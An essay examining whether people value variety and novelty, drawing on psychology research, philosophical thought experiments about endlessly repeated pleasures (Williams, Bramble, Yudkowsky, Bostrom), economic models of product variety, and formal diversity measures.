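Some psychologists argue that everyone needs novelty, even people who value other things more. They build on Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, which holds that people everywhere have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being connected to others). David González-Cutre and colleagues have proposed novelty as a fourth. They define it as a need for experiences that are new or depart from everyday routine, and they measure it with six statements such as "I feel I do novel things".

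Fernández-Espínola, Almagro and colleagues (2020), in *Complementing the Self-Determination Theory With the Need for Novelty*, set out six criteria that Ryan and Deci apply to any new candidate:

- Satisfying the need goes with well-being, and frustrating it goes with ill-being.
- The need identifies particular experiences that lead to well-being.
- It helps explain how people's circumstances affect their motivation and functioning.
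- It is a need people grow by satisfying, and doesn't arise only as a substitute when another need goes unmet.
- It comes before motivation in the chain of causes and isn't a result of it.
- It holds for people of all ages and cultures.

Novelty does fairly well on some of these. Several studies have found that people's answers about novelty form a group separate from their answers about competence, autonomy and relatedness. Fernández-Espínola and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,665 pupils in physical education classes and looked at what predicted whether they took part because they enjoyed or valued the class. Competence was the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.39, followed by novelty at 0.26, ahead of the other two established needs, relatedness (0.12) and autonomy (0.08).

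Bártolo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy, Competence, and Relatedness*, surveyed 500 members of Portuguese gyms. Those who felt they had more novelty in their lives enjoyed exercise more and were more satisfied with life, even after the researchers accounted for the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. The results were weaker for frustrated novelty, the feeling of being stuck in a routine. It was associated with less enjoyment of exercise, but its link with lower life satisfaction could easily have been due to chance, although the paper's abstract reports a negative association with both. In the same analysis, people who felt more frustrated about their competence enjoyed exercise more, an implausible result which suggests that the analysis couldn't fully separate eight closely related measures.

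The criteria about cause and effect are harder to meet. *Perceived Novelty Support and Psychological Needs Satisfaction in Physical Education* tries to address them by examining how teachers' support relates to pupils' needs. But both the Spanish pupils and the Portuguese gym members reported how much novelty they experienced in the same survey as their motivation or well-being. Keen pupils may notice more that is new in a lesson, and people who are happy with life may have more energy to try new things. To find out whether novelty comes first, researchers would have to vary how much people get or follow them over time.

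Universality is the criterion furthest from being met. The Spanish pupils all lived in the province of Huelva, the Portuguese adults were all gym members, and Fernández-Espínola and colleagues cite only one other study, of Japanese students learning English. A basic need should also benefit people who don't seek it, but they describe conflicting results on whether novelty does as much for these people. In one study, the connection between novelty and well-being depended on how open to experience a person was. In another, which combined novelty with variety, people's appetite for novelty made no difference.

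Schwartz's surveys reach many more countries, but some of the national samples are quite narrow too, such as factory workers in Shanghai and employed white people in one South African town. Happiness and Well-Being's *What is a Good Life?* outlines a much broader project, which planned to search ethnographies of 200 societies for references to happy, psychologically rich and perfectionist lives, and to study how obituaries praise the dead. Using obituaries would also answer Kashdan's complaint about checklists, since nobody prompted the writers to mention richness.

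### Traditions that prize repetition

Many people have built admired ways of life around repetition. The Rule of Saint Benedict, which has guided Christian monasteries since the sixth century, requires monks to recite all 150 psalms every week. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the Shinto shrine to the same design about every twenty years. Kashdan compares a monk, who has spent decades waking at the same hour in the same stone room and feels mostly contentment, with a friend who quits good jobs to learn glassblowing and sleeps on the night bus instead of in a hotel. He thinks nobody yet knows whose life went better.

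Oishi and colleagues argue that repetition might be good for people because nobody can make a life meaningful in a day, and people who find their lives meaningful tend to repeat activities such as praying or volunteering. Ritual often adds to their sense of meaning. Far more people in the nine countries chose a meaningful life than a psychologically rich one, so a future that offered constant novelty and left no room for routine would suit many of them badly.

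Still, these traditions contain more variety than the replay future. A monk who sings 150 psalms a week has variety without novelty, like the family with its seven dinners. The feasts and fasts of the church year add more variety. The shrine carpenters repeat a design partly so that each generation can teach the next, so people keep learning even though the building stays the same. Someone who loves these ways of life may want very little novelty but still object to repeating a single moment forever. The traditions are better evidence against a universal need for novelty than against a need for some variety.

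The purpose of the repetition also matters. A monk usually repeats a prayer out of devotion, not because he has compared every possible experience and found this one the most pleasant. He would probably see no point in repeating it without that devotion. So we can't infer from his practice whether he would accept repetition for pleasure alone.

### Wanting the world to be varied

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people want for themselves, which may differ from what they want for the world. A person can want a settled life in a varied world, and an adventurer may have no opinion about whether other people's lives resemble each other.

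Variety across lives can also come about without anyone wanting it. If everyone in the nine-country study got the life they picked, each country would have a mixture of happy, meaningful and rich lives. Respecting people's different wishes would be enough to produce this mixture, even if nobody thought it good in itself. So those differing wishes aren't evidence that people value variety across lives.

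Among Schwartz's values, universalism comes closest to a concern for the world's variety. It includes tolerance and protecting the welfare of all people and of nature, and it ranks second or third in all three sets of samples, far above stimulation. But someone could want to protect every person and every animal for its own sake without also valuing how different they are from each other.

The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country has joined, begins with the words "Conscious of the intrinsic value of biological diversity" and then lists other values, including ecological, economic, cultural and aesthetic ones. The treaty defines biological diversity as the variability among living things, both within and between species, so the value it recognises belongs to the variety of the whole, not to any single plant or animal. Governments around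 the world thus endorsed something like a preference for variety in nature, and stated it separately from nature's usefulness.

It is weaker evidence of what ordinary people want, because diplomats negotiated the wording and no government had to give up a measured amount of happiness to agree to it. It covers genes, species and ecosystems, and does not address whether human lives should differ. Someone who would regret losing a beetle species might not mind if a thousand strangers lived identical happy lives.

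## Whether the wish for variety within a life survives reflection

Surveys can measure how much variety people say they want in their own lives, but not whether they would still want it after considering where the wish comes from and what they might give up for it. Philosophers have mostly explored that question through imaginary lives. The hardest case for anyone who values variety is a very long life that repeats its single best moment without ever boring the person living it.

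### The repeated best moment

Suppose the best ten minutes of Marta's life were a solitary swim in a mountain lake, and she agrees to spend a million years repeating it. At the end of each swim, the lake, her body and her memory go back to how they were just before the first one. She will have about 53 billion swims, all equally wonderful, and she can't get bored. She agreed to this before the first swim, so she begins every swim knowing about the arrangement but not how many swims she has had.

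Marta isn't in pain, nobody is deceiving her and the lake is real, but something might still be wrong with her life. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about how people would live if technology had solved all their practical problems, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes boredom from boringness. He argues that people who could edit their own minds could abolish boredom, because it is a feeling, but not boringness, which is a property of what they are doing. Marta is never bored, but her life may still be boring, and that may be bad for her.

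Her life lacks more than variety, though, since she never learns anything, finishes a project or sees a friend. We can separate these losses by offering her 53 billion different ten-minute pleasures instead, each as good as the swim. She eats a ripe mango, hears a string quartet or watches a storm come in, and forgets each experience when it ends. She still has no friends, no projects and no chance to learn. How much better someone thinks this life is than the swims shows how much they care about variety. Someone who thinks it is no better must have objected to the swims for other reasons. Many people would probably put it only a little above the swims, and far below a life in which experiences build on one another.

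The length of the loop matters too. If Marta's entire eighty-year life repeated, she would live it 12,500 times in a million years, with a childhood, friends and work each time. That seems much less dreadful than the swims, although nothing in it is new after the first eighty years. Anyone who agrees cares more about variety within each stretch of life than about novelty compared with everything that has happened to them.

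### Williams and Fischer on endless life

Philosophers were arguing about repetition in very long lives well before Bostrom. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir that stops her ageing. At 342 she finds everything joyless. Williams thinks that anyone who lived forever would end up like her, and that immortality would be "where conceivable at all, intolerable" (quoted in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*). He also thinks that death is usually an evil for the person who dies.

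Williams's argument rests on what he calls categorical desires, which *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) describes as desires that don't depend on assuming one will be alive. Someone may want dinner tonight only because she expects to be alive, but her desire to finish her novel gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams thinks death is bad because it frustrates such desires, and that an endless life would also be bad because it would use them up. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person like her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, she has little reason now to want that future, since the person enjoying it will hardly be her.

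The same reasoning applies to Marta's million years. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticism that Williams's argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an immortal one. It also points out that nobody knows whether a real person would want to die after 342 years.

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He argues that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove she can may have no reason to climb it again. But he thinks people can keep returning to good food, sex, music or prayer, as long as they leave time between occasions. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) similarly objects that Williams assumes people need novel experiences to avoid boredom, when they can take pleasure in repeated ones.

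Fischer is probably right about what bores people, since satiation usually wears off with time. But the good endless life he describes rotates many pleasures, so it is already varied. His defense of returning to the same pleasures is not a defense of repeating a single moment with nothing in between.

Fischer's reply doesn't settle Marta's case either, because she can't be bored whatever she does. Williams says we could imagine boredom away if it were just an unpleasant side effect of endless life, but he thinks it is more like a perception of how little a person's surroundings have to offer. On this view, removing boredom would hide the problem without fixing it. But that argument works only if boredom is a reliable guide to what the surroundings offer, and people sometimes feel bored only because something they haven't noticed is distracting them. Williams therefore needs another reason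 to think that Marta is missing something.

### Whether repeated pleasures add anything

Hedonists think she isn't. They hold that only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly for the person living it. They usually count each pleasure in proportion to how pleasurable it is, so 53 billion equally pleasant swims are worth 53 billion times as much as one. Hedonists often defend their view with the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only by affecting what her experiences are like. Marta's last swim feels exactly like her first, so it is hard to see how the earlier swims could have made it worth less to her.

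Most people will still feel that something has gone wrong, and hedonists have an explanation for that too. Chris Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which a man called Porky spends many years having sex with pigs and never suffers from disease, loneliness or boredom. Heathwood suggests that we notice the lack of dignity, virtue or achievement in Porky's life and mistake it for a lack of well-being. Marta's million years might likewise be undignified, or make a poor biography, and still be very good for her.

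Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, takes the other side while remaining a hedonist. He argues that purely repeated pleasures, those that bring nothing qualitatively new in terms of pleasurableness into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to how well that life goes as a whole. If he is right, Marta's million years are worth no more to her than the first ten minutes.

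Bramble uses the thesis to explain why Porky's life isn't a good one however long it lasts. He thinks that bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, whereas each new friend, subject or work of art brings a different pleasure. Heathwood objected that Porky could travel between farms, move on to other animals and add drugs and bondage equipment. Bramble replies that most of these would be new ways of getting the same pleasure. So swimming somewhere else wouldn't help Marta either, unless it felt good in a different way.

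Bramble gives two further cases in a handbook chapter, *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*. Someone might laugh just as hard every time she rewatches a silly sitcom, but the repeats seem a waste of her time. An oyster might feel mild pleasure, like that of a drunk person floating in a warm bath, but extra years of it seem to do nothing for the oyster. Here Bramble claims only that repeated pleasures make "little or no" contribution to well-being, which is easier to believe than the claim that they make none.

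The obvious counterexamples are small daily pleasures, such as a morning coffee or the scent of a favourite flower. Bramble answers that many of these aren't pure repeats, because the coffee tastes different in a new café or over a new conversation. Bramble adds that even pure repeats can be useful, since they refresh people and sustain them until the next new pleasure. Neither answer applies to Marta's swims, which are identical and lead to nothing else.

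They don't seem to cover every ordinary case, either. Suppose a woman in the last hour of her life smells a gardenia for the hundredth time, and it is exactly as lovely as before. The pleasure can't refresh her for anything later. On Bramble's stricter view it does her no good at all, which is hard to accept.

### A dilemma about pain

In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue that if repeated pains count, Bramble must accept both an asymmetry between pleasure and pain that they find deeply implausible and implausible advice about how to live. For example, his view would imply that a woman who had already felt every kind of pleasure open to her would be better off dying than living fifty more happy years with one headache.

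If repeated pleasures and pains don't count, they argue, an eternity of pleasure can be just as good for someone as an eternity of suffering. Suppose two people have each felt the same bliss and the same agony once. One then repeats the bliss forever, and the other repeats the agony. Since the repeats don't count, their lives are equally good.

Bramble's softer wording has the same problem. Suppose Marta's first swim is worth 10 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never reaches 20 however many times she swims. If every toothache subtracts 1, twenty toothaches outweigh any number of swims. If each toothache is instead half as bad as the one before, a million years of them subtracts less than 2. A slower rate of decline would change these numbers, but the totals would still have a limit.

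Timmerman and Pereira conclude that we should either return to ordinary hedonism or give hedonism up. People who value variety could give it up by counting every pleasure and pain at full value and treating variety as a further good. On this view, eternal bliss is far better than eternal suffering, and the dying woman's gardenia is good for her. Marta's million years are good too, but a varied million years with as much pleasure would be better. But unless variety is worth infinitely more than pleasure, enough swims will outweigh a much shorter life full of variety. That drawback is easier to accept than the idea that toothaches stop mattering, so this is the more defensible way to object to Marta's swims. The objection concerns only one person's life, and leaves open whether a second person's identical swim would be worth less because Marta had already had hers.

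### Which repetition is boring

Every life is full of repetition, so anyone who values variety has to say which repetitions matter. Yudkowsky sorts them by level. The bottom level includes breathing and cell division, which support everything else and have so few possible variations that nobody could avoid repeating them. The top level includes thinking and caring about other minds, which stay constant but leave room for an immense number of particular thoughts and acts. He thinks we should want novelty at the levels in between, in things such as plots, games and conversations.

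A long marriage fits this scheme. Someone married to the same person for fifty years may never want a different spouse, but would soon object to having the same conversation every evening.

To show why the top level should be exempt, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one is different. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code and sees itself running the same routine for every move. He thinks a mind could reasonably not be bored by that kind of repetition. Changing a few colours in a video game has the opposite problem, because the details differ but the player is still repeating the same level.

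On Yudkowsky's account, an experience counts as new if people can still learn something from it. By that measure, Marta's swims would stop being new after the first if she could remember it. Many things that people wouldn't give up also fail the test, like a parent's goodnight kiss, from which the child learned everything there was to learn years ago. Some people also play the same racing game thousands of times and love it. They may be noticing finer details each time, or enjoying the company, but it would be odd to tell them to stop if they weren't. Yudkowsky says he is describing how boredom should work in the long run, not how it works in people now, so these cases don't refute him, but they do suggest that learning is only part of what people want from their time.

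### Editing boredom out of people

Even Yudkowsky would allow some changes to boredom. In his early *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he has since replaced, he proposed that minds that can observe their own lowest-level workings should switch off boredom for what they see there. He wouldn't accept switching it off everywhere, because he wanted any endless supply of fun to be new to a mind that could still sense repetition.

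*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on LessWrong, proposes letting people remove boredom altogether or choose when to feel it. The author reasons that boredom was useful partly because it drove people to make discoveries, but that new discoveries may one day improve life too little to be worth any unhappiness. The author sees editing an emotion as a more direct way to manage feelings, which people already do by avoiding company that makes them miserable.

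In the comments, a reader answered that a steady state, or a finite cycle of states, is morally equivalent to death. The author asked what the reader would do if the exciting truths ran out and a technology could supply the same thrill directly. The reader said they would refuse it and rather die, and compared the thrill to a drug that makes people happy forever but cuts them off from reality.

The drug comparison doesn't apply to Marta, since she is enjoying a real lake. The claim about death does apply, but unlike a dead person, she has 53 billion wonderful experiences. Her later swims are no better than death only if, as Bramble thinks, they add nothing to her life. The reader's other reason was that they valued creativity for its own sake, which they called a value judgement. The post's author doesn't share that judgement, and neither persuaded the other.

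If people were glad after an edit that removed their boredom, that wouldn't settle the matter, because the edit itself can produce the approval. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, is a mind running on a computer, with software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. At one point he can imagine nothing more satisfying than carving his two hundred thousandth table leg. If the software had made him love counting sand, he would have endorsed that just as warmly. The judgement that counts is therefore the one people make before the edit, while they can still feel bored.

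### Whether evolution undermines the wish

The most serious reason to give up the wish for variety is that it may have evolved only to make people explore, and would no longer be useful if there were nothing left to learn. Evolution would have produced the wish whether or not variety made people's lives better, so having the wish is no evidence that variety is good.

This argument depends on the evolutionary story being the main explanation of why people value interestingness, and it may not be. Bostrom discusses it as one of four hypotheses. In Marta's second life, with its 53 billion different pleasures, she learns nothing that she can keep. Someone who still prefers that life to the swims wants more than the lasting knowledge that exploration evolved to provide, though the wish may simply have spread beyond its original purpose, as evolved wishes often do.

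The argument also depends on the principle that a wish loses its authority once it stops doing what it evolved to do. Few people would apply that principle consistently. Yudkowsky points out that sex is still fun with birth control. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and nobody thinks they should stop loving them when they learn why parental love evolved.

Hedonists have a further difficulty, because pleasure evolved too. It steered our ancestors towards food, warmth and mates. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish for variety, it should also discredit the belief that pleasure is good, and then hedonists have no reason to value Marta's swims either. As Bramble notes, some philosophers have used the same kind of argument to defend hedonism against the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that could give people any experiences they liked. They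 too must explain why pleasure should be exempt.

Some hedonists answer that we know the goodness of pleasure directly, by feeling it, whereas we have only intuitions about everything else. Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that this is a bad argument. On one view he considers, the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling. Someone could then know the feeling perfectly and still need a further judgement to conclude that it was good, and evolution could have shaped that judgement as easily as it shaped the taste for novelty. If instead things are good only because people want them, the origin of a wish matters only if learning about it makes the wish go away.

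So the debunking argument probably fails as a reason to dismiss variety while keeping pleasure. But nobody has to go on wanting variety. After reflecting on the evolutionary story, some people may no longer care whether Marta's swims are all the same. Others may care as much as before, and neither group is necessarily mistaken.

### Whether novelty would run out

The argument about lost usefulness assumes that there will one day be nothing left to learn. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt this. He starts with a passage about Peer, who has carved 162,329 table legs after mastering higher mathematics, writing more than three hundred comic operas and studying the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying and asks whether a mind could really run out of better things to do than carve table legs.

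Yudkowsky admits that learning uses up fun. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that changes one part and leaves the rest alone. They have less to learn from a second cube, and not much more from a larger one. A cleverer mind sees sooner that different problems are really the same, so it uses up any given set of problems faster. But it can also understand problems that were previously out of reach, as group theory is for a chimpanzee. He thinks that the supply of interesting problems grows much faster than intelligence does, so a mind that keeps improving would leave each level long before it ran out of problems there.

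Yudkowsky cites the busy beaver problem as evidence that deep insights might never end. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, and the problem is to find the most steps a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops, among machines that eventually stop. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states the answer is 47,176,870, which mathematicians only suspected when Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 and proved in 2024. No single program can find the answer for every number of states, which suggests that larger machines will keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he grants that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

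That concession matters, because an endless supply of new problems is no use to people who don't find them interesting. The ordinary supply may be enough for a life that is long but not endless. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books, and reading them all at one a day would take around 356,000 years. Many of those books repeat each other, but people would write new ones in the meantime.

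Bostrom is less optimistic about important discoveries. He expects objective interestingness will probably peak around the time superintelligent machines are developed and eventually fall well below its level in even the dullest periods of human history, because the most important discoveries will already have been made. He also thinks that in a very long life, each extra year would soon bring less of interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes him joking that his students won't find his lectures as interesting as they found a toy xylophone at the age of one. So novelty falls steeply even in ordinary lives, yet most adults don't wish they were babies again. Bostrom suggests that greater sophistication makes up for some of the loss.

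He doesn't think life after the great discoveries need be monotonous. It could be "like a living kaleidoscope", with patterns that keep changing under fixed rules. If people ran out of art, they could adjust their standards of interestingness to notice ever finer differences. Taken far enough, this would allow the superficial novelty Yudkowsky objects to in the game that changes only its colours. Someone who resets her standards whenever she runs out of novelty only makes it easier for things to count as new, unlike a wine taster who finds a real difference by learning to tell two vineyards apart.

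Bostrom also notes that some pleasures don't depend on novelty. He suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. But that is only a little over two cups a day from birth, so each cup, like Fischer's repeatable pleasures, comes in the middle of a day that contains other things.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) observes that Bostrom thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning in such a future but doesn't say how to weigh one kind of value against another. The same problem arises for variety. A woman deciding whether to accept Marta's offer would want to know how much pleasure it is worth giving up for a varied life, and she can't work that out from the arguments about boredom, evolution and repeated pleasures.

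## How economists measure variety and put a price on it

Economists put a price on variety in the goods people buy by asking how much extra money would make someone with a narrow range of products as well off as someone with a wide one. If £126 spent on five kinds of food is as good for a shopper as £100 spent on ten, the other five kinds are worth £26 to that shopper.

### The taste for variety in the standard model

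Most of these estimates use a model that Dixit and Stiglitz published in 1977 in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*. They wanted to know whether markets offer the right number of products. Making fewer kinds saves resources, because each kind has a setup cost, but gives people less variety. To weigh the savings against the loss, they needed to know how much people lose when variety falls. They pointed out that economists' ordinary assumptions about preferences already include a taste for variety. Someone who is indifferent between a unit of one good and a unit of another will prefer half a unit of each.

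In the simplest version of the model, a person who consumes the amounts x₁ to xₙ of n different goods has a utility, or level of well-being, of

V = (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)^(1/r)

The sum in brackets is the one Read and Loewenstein used for oranges and candy bars, with every good equally well liked, and r again lies between 0 and 1. Economists usually describe the goods by their elasticity of substitution, s, which equals 1/(1 − r). If s is 4 and one good's price rises by 1% relative to another's, people buy about 4% less of it relative to the other. Near-copies have a very high s because a small price difference makes people switch.

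Suppose every good costs p and the person has E to spend. The best plan is to buy the same amount of each, which is E/(np). Putting this into the formula gives

V = (n × (E/(np))ʳ)^(1/r) = n^(1/r − 1) × E/p = n^(1/(s−1)) × E/p

The person buys E/p units in total however many kinds there are, so variety affects utility only through the factor n^(1/(s−1)). When s is 4, the exponent is 1/3, and doubling the number of kinds multiplies utility by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, which is as good as having 26% more to spend. The same doubling would double utility if s were 2, but add only 0.7% if s were 100.

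Under this formula, each doubling of the number of kinds brings the same percentage gain. Lancaster (1990), in *The Economics of Product Variety*, calls this an insatiable taste for variety. He also points out that a person with these preferences would buy every brand on sale, which people do in few real markets, if any.

### One person's mixture or many people's favourites

Dixit and Stiglitz noted that their model could describe consumers who each want a mixture or consumers who want different things from one another. A bakery that sells equal numbers of rye and white loaves would have the same total sales whether every customer alternated between them or half always bought rye and the other half always bought white.

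The difference matters when asking whether people want varied lives. On the second reading, no customer wants variety for themselves. Each would happily eat the same loaf forever, and a wider range is good only because it gives more people a loaf they love. A future in which everyone replayed their favourite experience would suit these customers perfectly.

Economists often can't tell from market totals which interpretation is right. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) shows that different populations of consumers can produce the same market demand, and that the same price change may help or harm these populations by different amounts.

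Household purchase records are more useful. Luohan Academy's *Welfare Gains from Product Variety* reports that Neiman and Vavra (2019) used such records and found that a typical household's spending could become more concentrated on a few preferred products while spending across all households became more spread out. That fits the second reading, since a wider choice of products seems to have helped people find their favourites. It can't be the full explanation, because shoppers also switch flavours of the same snack between trips.

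### Pricing imported goods

The best-known estimate of the value of variety comes from research on international trade. Broda and Weinstein (2006), in *Globalization and the Gains From Variety*, calculated how much Americans gained from new imported varieties between 1972 and 2001. An ordinary price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, so it leaves out the benefit of more choice.

*Are We Underestimating the Gains from Globalization for the United States?* (Broda and Weinstein, 2005) explains the method for general readers. It defines a variety as one good from one country, so all French red wine in ordinary bottles is a single variety. By this count, the number of imported varieties more than tripled. The typical good came from six countries in 1972 and twelve in 2001.

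In a simplified version of their method, they multiply the ordinary price index by

(old number of varieties / new number of varieties)^(1/(s−1))

For example, the United States imported roasted coffee from 25 countries in 1972 and from 52 in 2001. If s were 4, the increase would be as good for coffee drinkers as a 22% cut in the price. The full study also accounts for spending on each variety and estimates s separately for each category of goods. Between 1972 and 1988, crude oil had the most interchangeable varieties and footwear the least.

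Broda and Weinstein found that the ordinary index had overstated the rise in import prices by 28% over the period, or 1.2 percentage points a year. Imports made up about a tenth of the economy, and Broda and Weinstein valued the extra varieties at 2.6% of GDP, or roughly $260 billion.

Broda and Weinstein inferred the gain to shoppers from how their purchases respond to prices, rather than by asking them whether they were better off. They assumed that the Dixit–Stiglitz model is right and that no American products disappeared when foreign ones arrived.

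Feenstra and Weinstein (2017), in *Globalization, Markups, and US Welfare*, give three reasons why the estimate might be too high. In the standard model, people would buy a little of every good however high the price, which may exaggerate what a new good is worth to them. New products may also add less as the market gets crowded, and imports may drive some domestic products out. Using a model that allows for all three, they estimated that American welfare rose by 0.85% between 1992 and 2005. That total is about as large as the older method would give, but only about half of it came from variety, after subtracting the American products that vanished. The rest came from competition that reduced firms' markups over their costs.

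### When price responses don't reveal the taste for variety

A more basic problem is that the standard formula uses one number, s, to determine both how readily people switch between goods and how much they gain from having more of them. In *Love-for-Variety*, Matsuyama and Ushchev (2023) examine what happens when economists apply the formula to people whose preferences don't fit it. In three families of models, if goods become easier to substitute as the range grows, each addition matters less and the formula overstates the gain. In two other families, the formula understates it, possibly by a lot.

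*Not-so-Cleansing Recessions* (2025) uses a model that separates how much people value variety from how they respond to prices. It multiplies the standard formula by n^(q − 1/(s−1)), so that utility from fixed spending grows with the number of products, n, as n^q, where q can be any size. If q is 0, people gain nothing from having more products to choose from, but with the same products and budget, they buy exactly what they would if q were 1. So we can't infer how much people value variety from how they respond to prices unless we assume a link between the two.

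Marta's case shows how much the exponent matters. Under the standard formula with s at 4, 53 billion different ten-minute pleasures would be worth about 3,800 times as much as 53 billion identical swims. With s at 11, they would be worth only about 12 times as much. We can't tell from data on coffee and shoes which figure is closer to the truth, or whether either means anything at that scale.

Some newer studies look at what happens when the range itself changes. *Consumer Surplus from Suppliers* (Baqaee, Burstein and colleagues, 2023) examines Belgian firms. When a firm gained or lost 1% of its suppliers, its cost of producing one more unit fell or rose by about 0.3%. The standard formula gives the same result when s is a little above 4. Part of the gain may come from better suppliers rather than more varied ones, though, and firms don't enjoy variety for its own sake, so any value it has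 here is purely instrumental. Kroft, Laliberté and Leal-Vizcaíno (2019) concluded that shoppers value variety highly. To help separate the effect of variety from that of price, they used the fact that retail chains often charge the same price in all their stores.

Even a perfect estimate from purchases would take people's taste for variety as given. The students who planned three different snacks and later wanted fewer kinds would appear in the data to have a strong taste for variety, and an economist would count their mistake as a benefit. Purchases also can't show whether someone would still want variety on reflection, or wants it for its own sake.

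### Too many products and too much choice

Adding variety can take more labour than it is worth. Suppose a village has 100 hours of labour for baking. Each kind of bread takes 5 hours to set up, and each loaf then takes one hour. With n kinds, the village gets 100 − 5n loaves. If s, the elasticity of substitution between breads, is 4, the value of those loaves is n^(1/3) × (100 − 5n). That value is 95 with one kind, about 128 with five, which is the best number, and about 108 with ten. If the breads are near-copies, with s at 11, the best number is two.

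Economists disagree about whether markets get this balance right. Edward Chamberlin, who developed the theory of competition between similar products in the 1930s, thought markets always offer too many products. In Dixit and Stiglitz's main case, the market offers the best number possible if every firm has to cover its own costs, but fewer than would be best with subsidies. Lancaster argued that Chamberlin reached his conclusion by ignoring the benefits of variety, and that Dixit and Stiglitz overstated them. In other models, the answer depends on the circumstances.

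A market can offer too much variety because a new brand may cover its costs by taking customers from similar brands, while adding little that anyone values. Lancaster also points out that shops may carry more brands when each customer knows only a few of them, since firms can charge more when customers can't compare everything, and higher prices attract more firms.

Offering many options can also put buyers off. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment at a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. When the stall displayed 24 jams, 60% of passers-by stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam. With six jams, 40% stopped and 30% of them bought some. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

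Choice overload doesn't happen everywhere. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

Choice overload is a reason to limit how many options people have to compare, not how varied their lives are. A guest at a twelve-course dinner eats many different foods without having to choose any of them. The jam buyers had to compare 24 options, though they would probably have taken home only one jar.

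### Measures that count difference

Dixit and Stiglitz's simplest model leaves out what Stirling calls disparity. It treats every pair of goods as equally different, so a second brand of rye bread adds as much as the first croissant.

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in 1992 that takes disparity into account. It starts with a distance between every two kinds. The distance from one kind to a group is the distance to its nearest member. The diversity D of a set S is then

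D(S) = the largest value, over every kind x in S, of D(S without x) + distance from x to the rest of S

and a single kind on its own has a diversity of 0. The definition is recursive, meaning that we find the diversity of a set from the diversity of smaller sets.

Suppose Danish and Norwegian are 1 apart and Basque is 10 from each. The diversity of a pair is the distance between its two languages. To get the diversity of all three with Weitzman's measure, we remove one language and add its distance from the nearest remaining language to the diversity of the remaining pair. Removing Danish gives 1 + 10 and removing Basque gives 10 + 1, so the answer is 11 either way. If Basque dies out, diversity falls from 11 to 1, a loss of 10. If Danish dies out instead, it falls to 10, a loss of 1. But if Norwegian then dies out too, the loss is 10, because no similar language is left. *Valuing Diversity*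 (Livermore 2024) suggests using Weitzman's measure for subjective experiences.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) start from attributes instead of distances. They give each attribute a weight, and a set's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. We could give a weight of 9 to what Danish and Norwegian share, 1 to what is unique to each of them, and 10 to what is unique to Basque. Losing Danish then reduces diversity by 1, and losing Basque reduces it by 10, as before. This approach makes it clearer why a loss matters, but somebody has to list the attributes and decide how much each one is worth.

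Neither measure accounts for balance. By either measure, a world with a billion Danish speakers and one Basque speaker is as diverse as a world with equal numbers of each. Weitzman's measure can also overstate the diversity of near-copies. If 10,001 versions of Marta's swim are each 0.001 from all the others, their diversity is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, the same as that of Danish and Basque. With enough slightly different versions, an almost perfectly repetitive future could score higher than any ordinary collection of very different things.

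### Effective numbers

Another approach is to calculate a collection's effective number of kinds, which is how many equally common and completely different kinds would be just as diverse. If we ignore similarity, a common way to find it is to square each kind's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Feenstra and Weinstein use the same calculation to count exporters in an industry. For the concert season with shares of 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the squares add up to about 0.71, so the effective number of kinds is about 1.41, although the season has three kinds of music.

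In 2012, the mathematician Tom Leinster and the ecologist Christina Cobbold added similarity to such measures. They give each pair of kinds a similarity z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). In one version, the effective number is

1 / (the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × zᵢⱼ over every i and j)

where pᵢ is the share of kind i. The sum is the average similarity of two items drawn at random. Suppose two kinds are equally common and have a similarity of 0.9. Each kind paired with itself contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The two mixed pairings contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 each. The total is 0.95, so the two kinds count as 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

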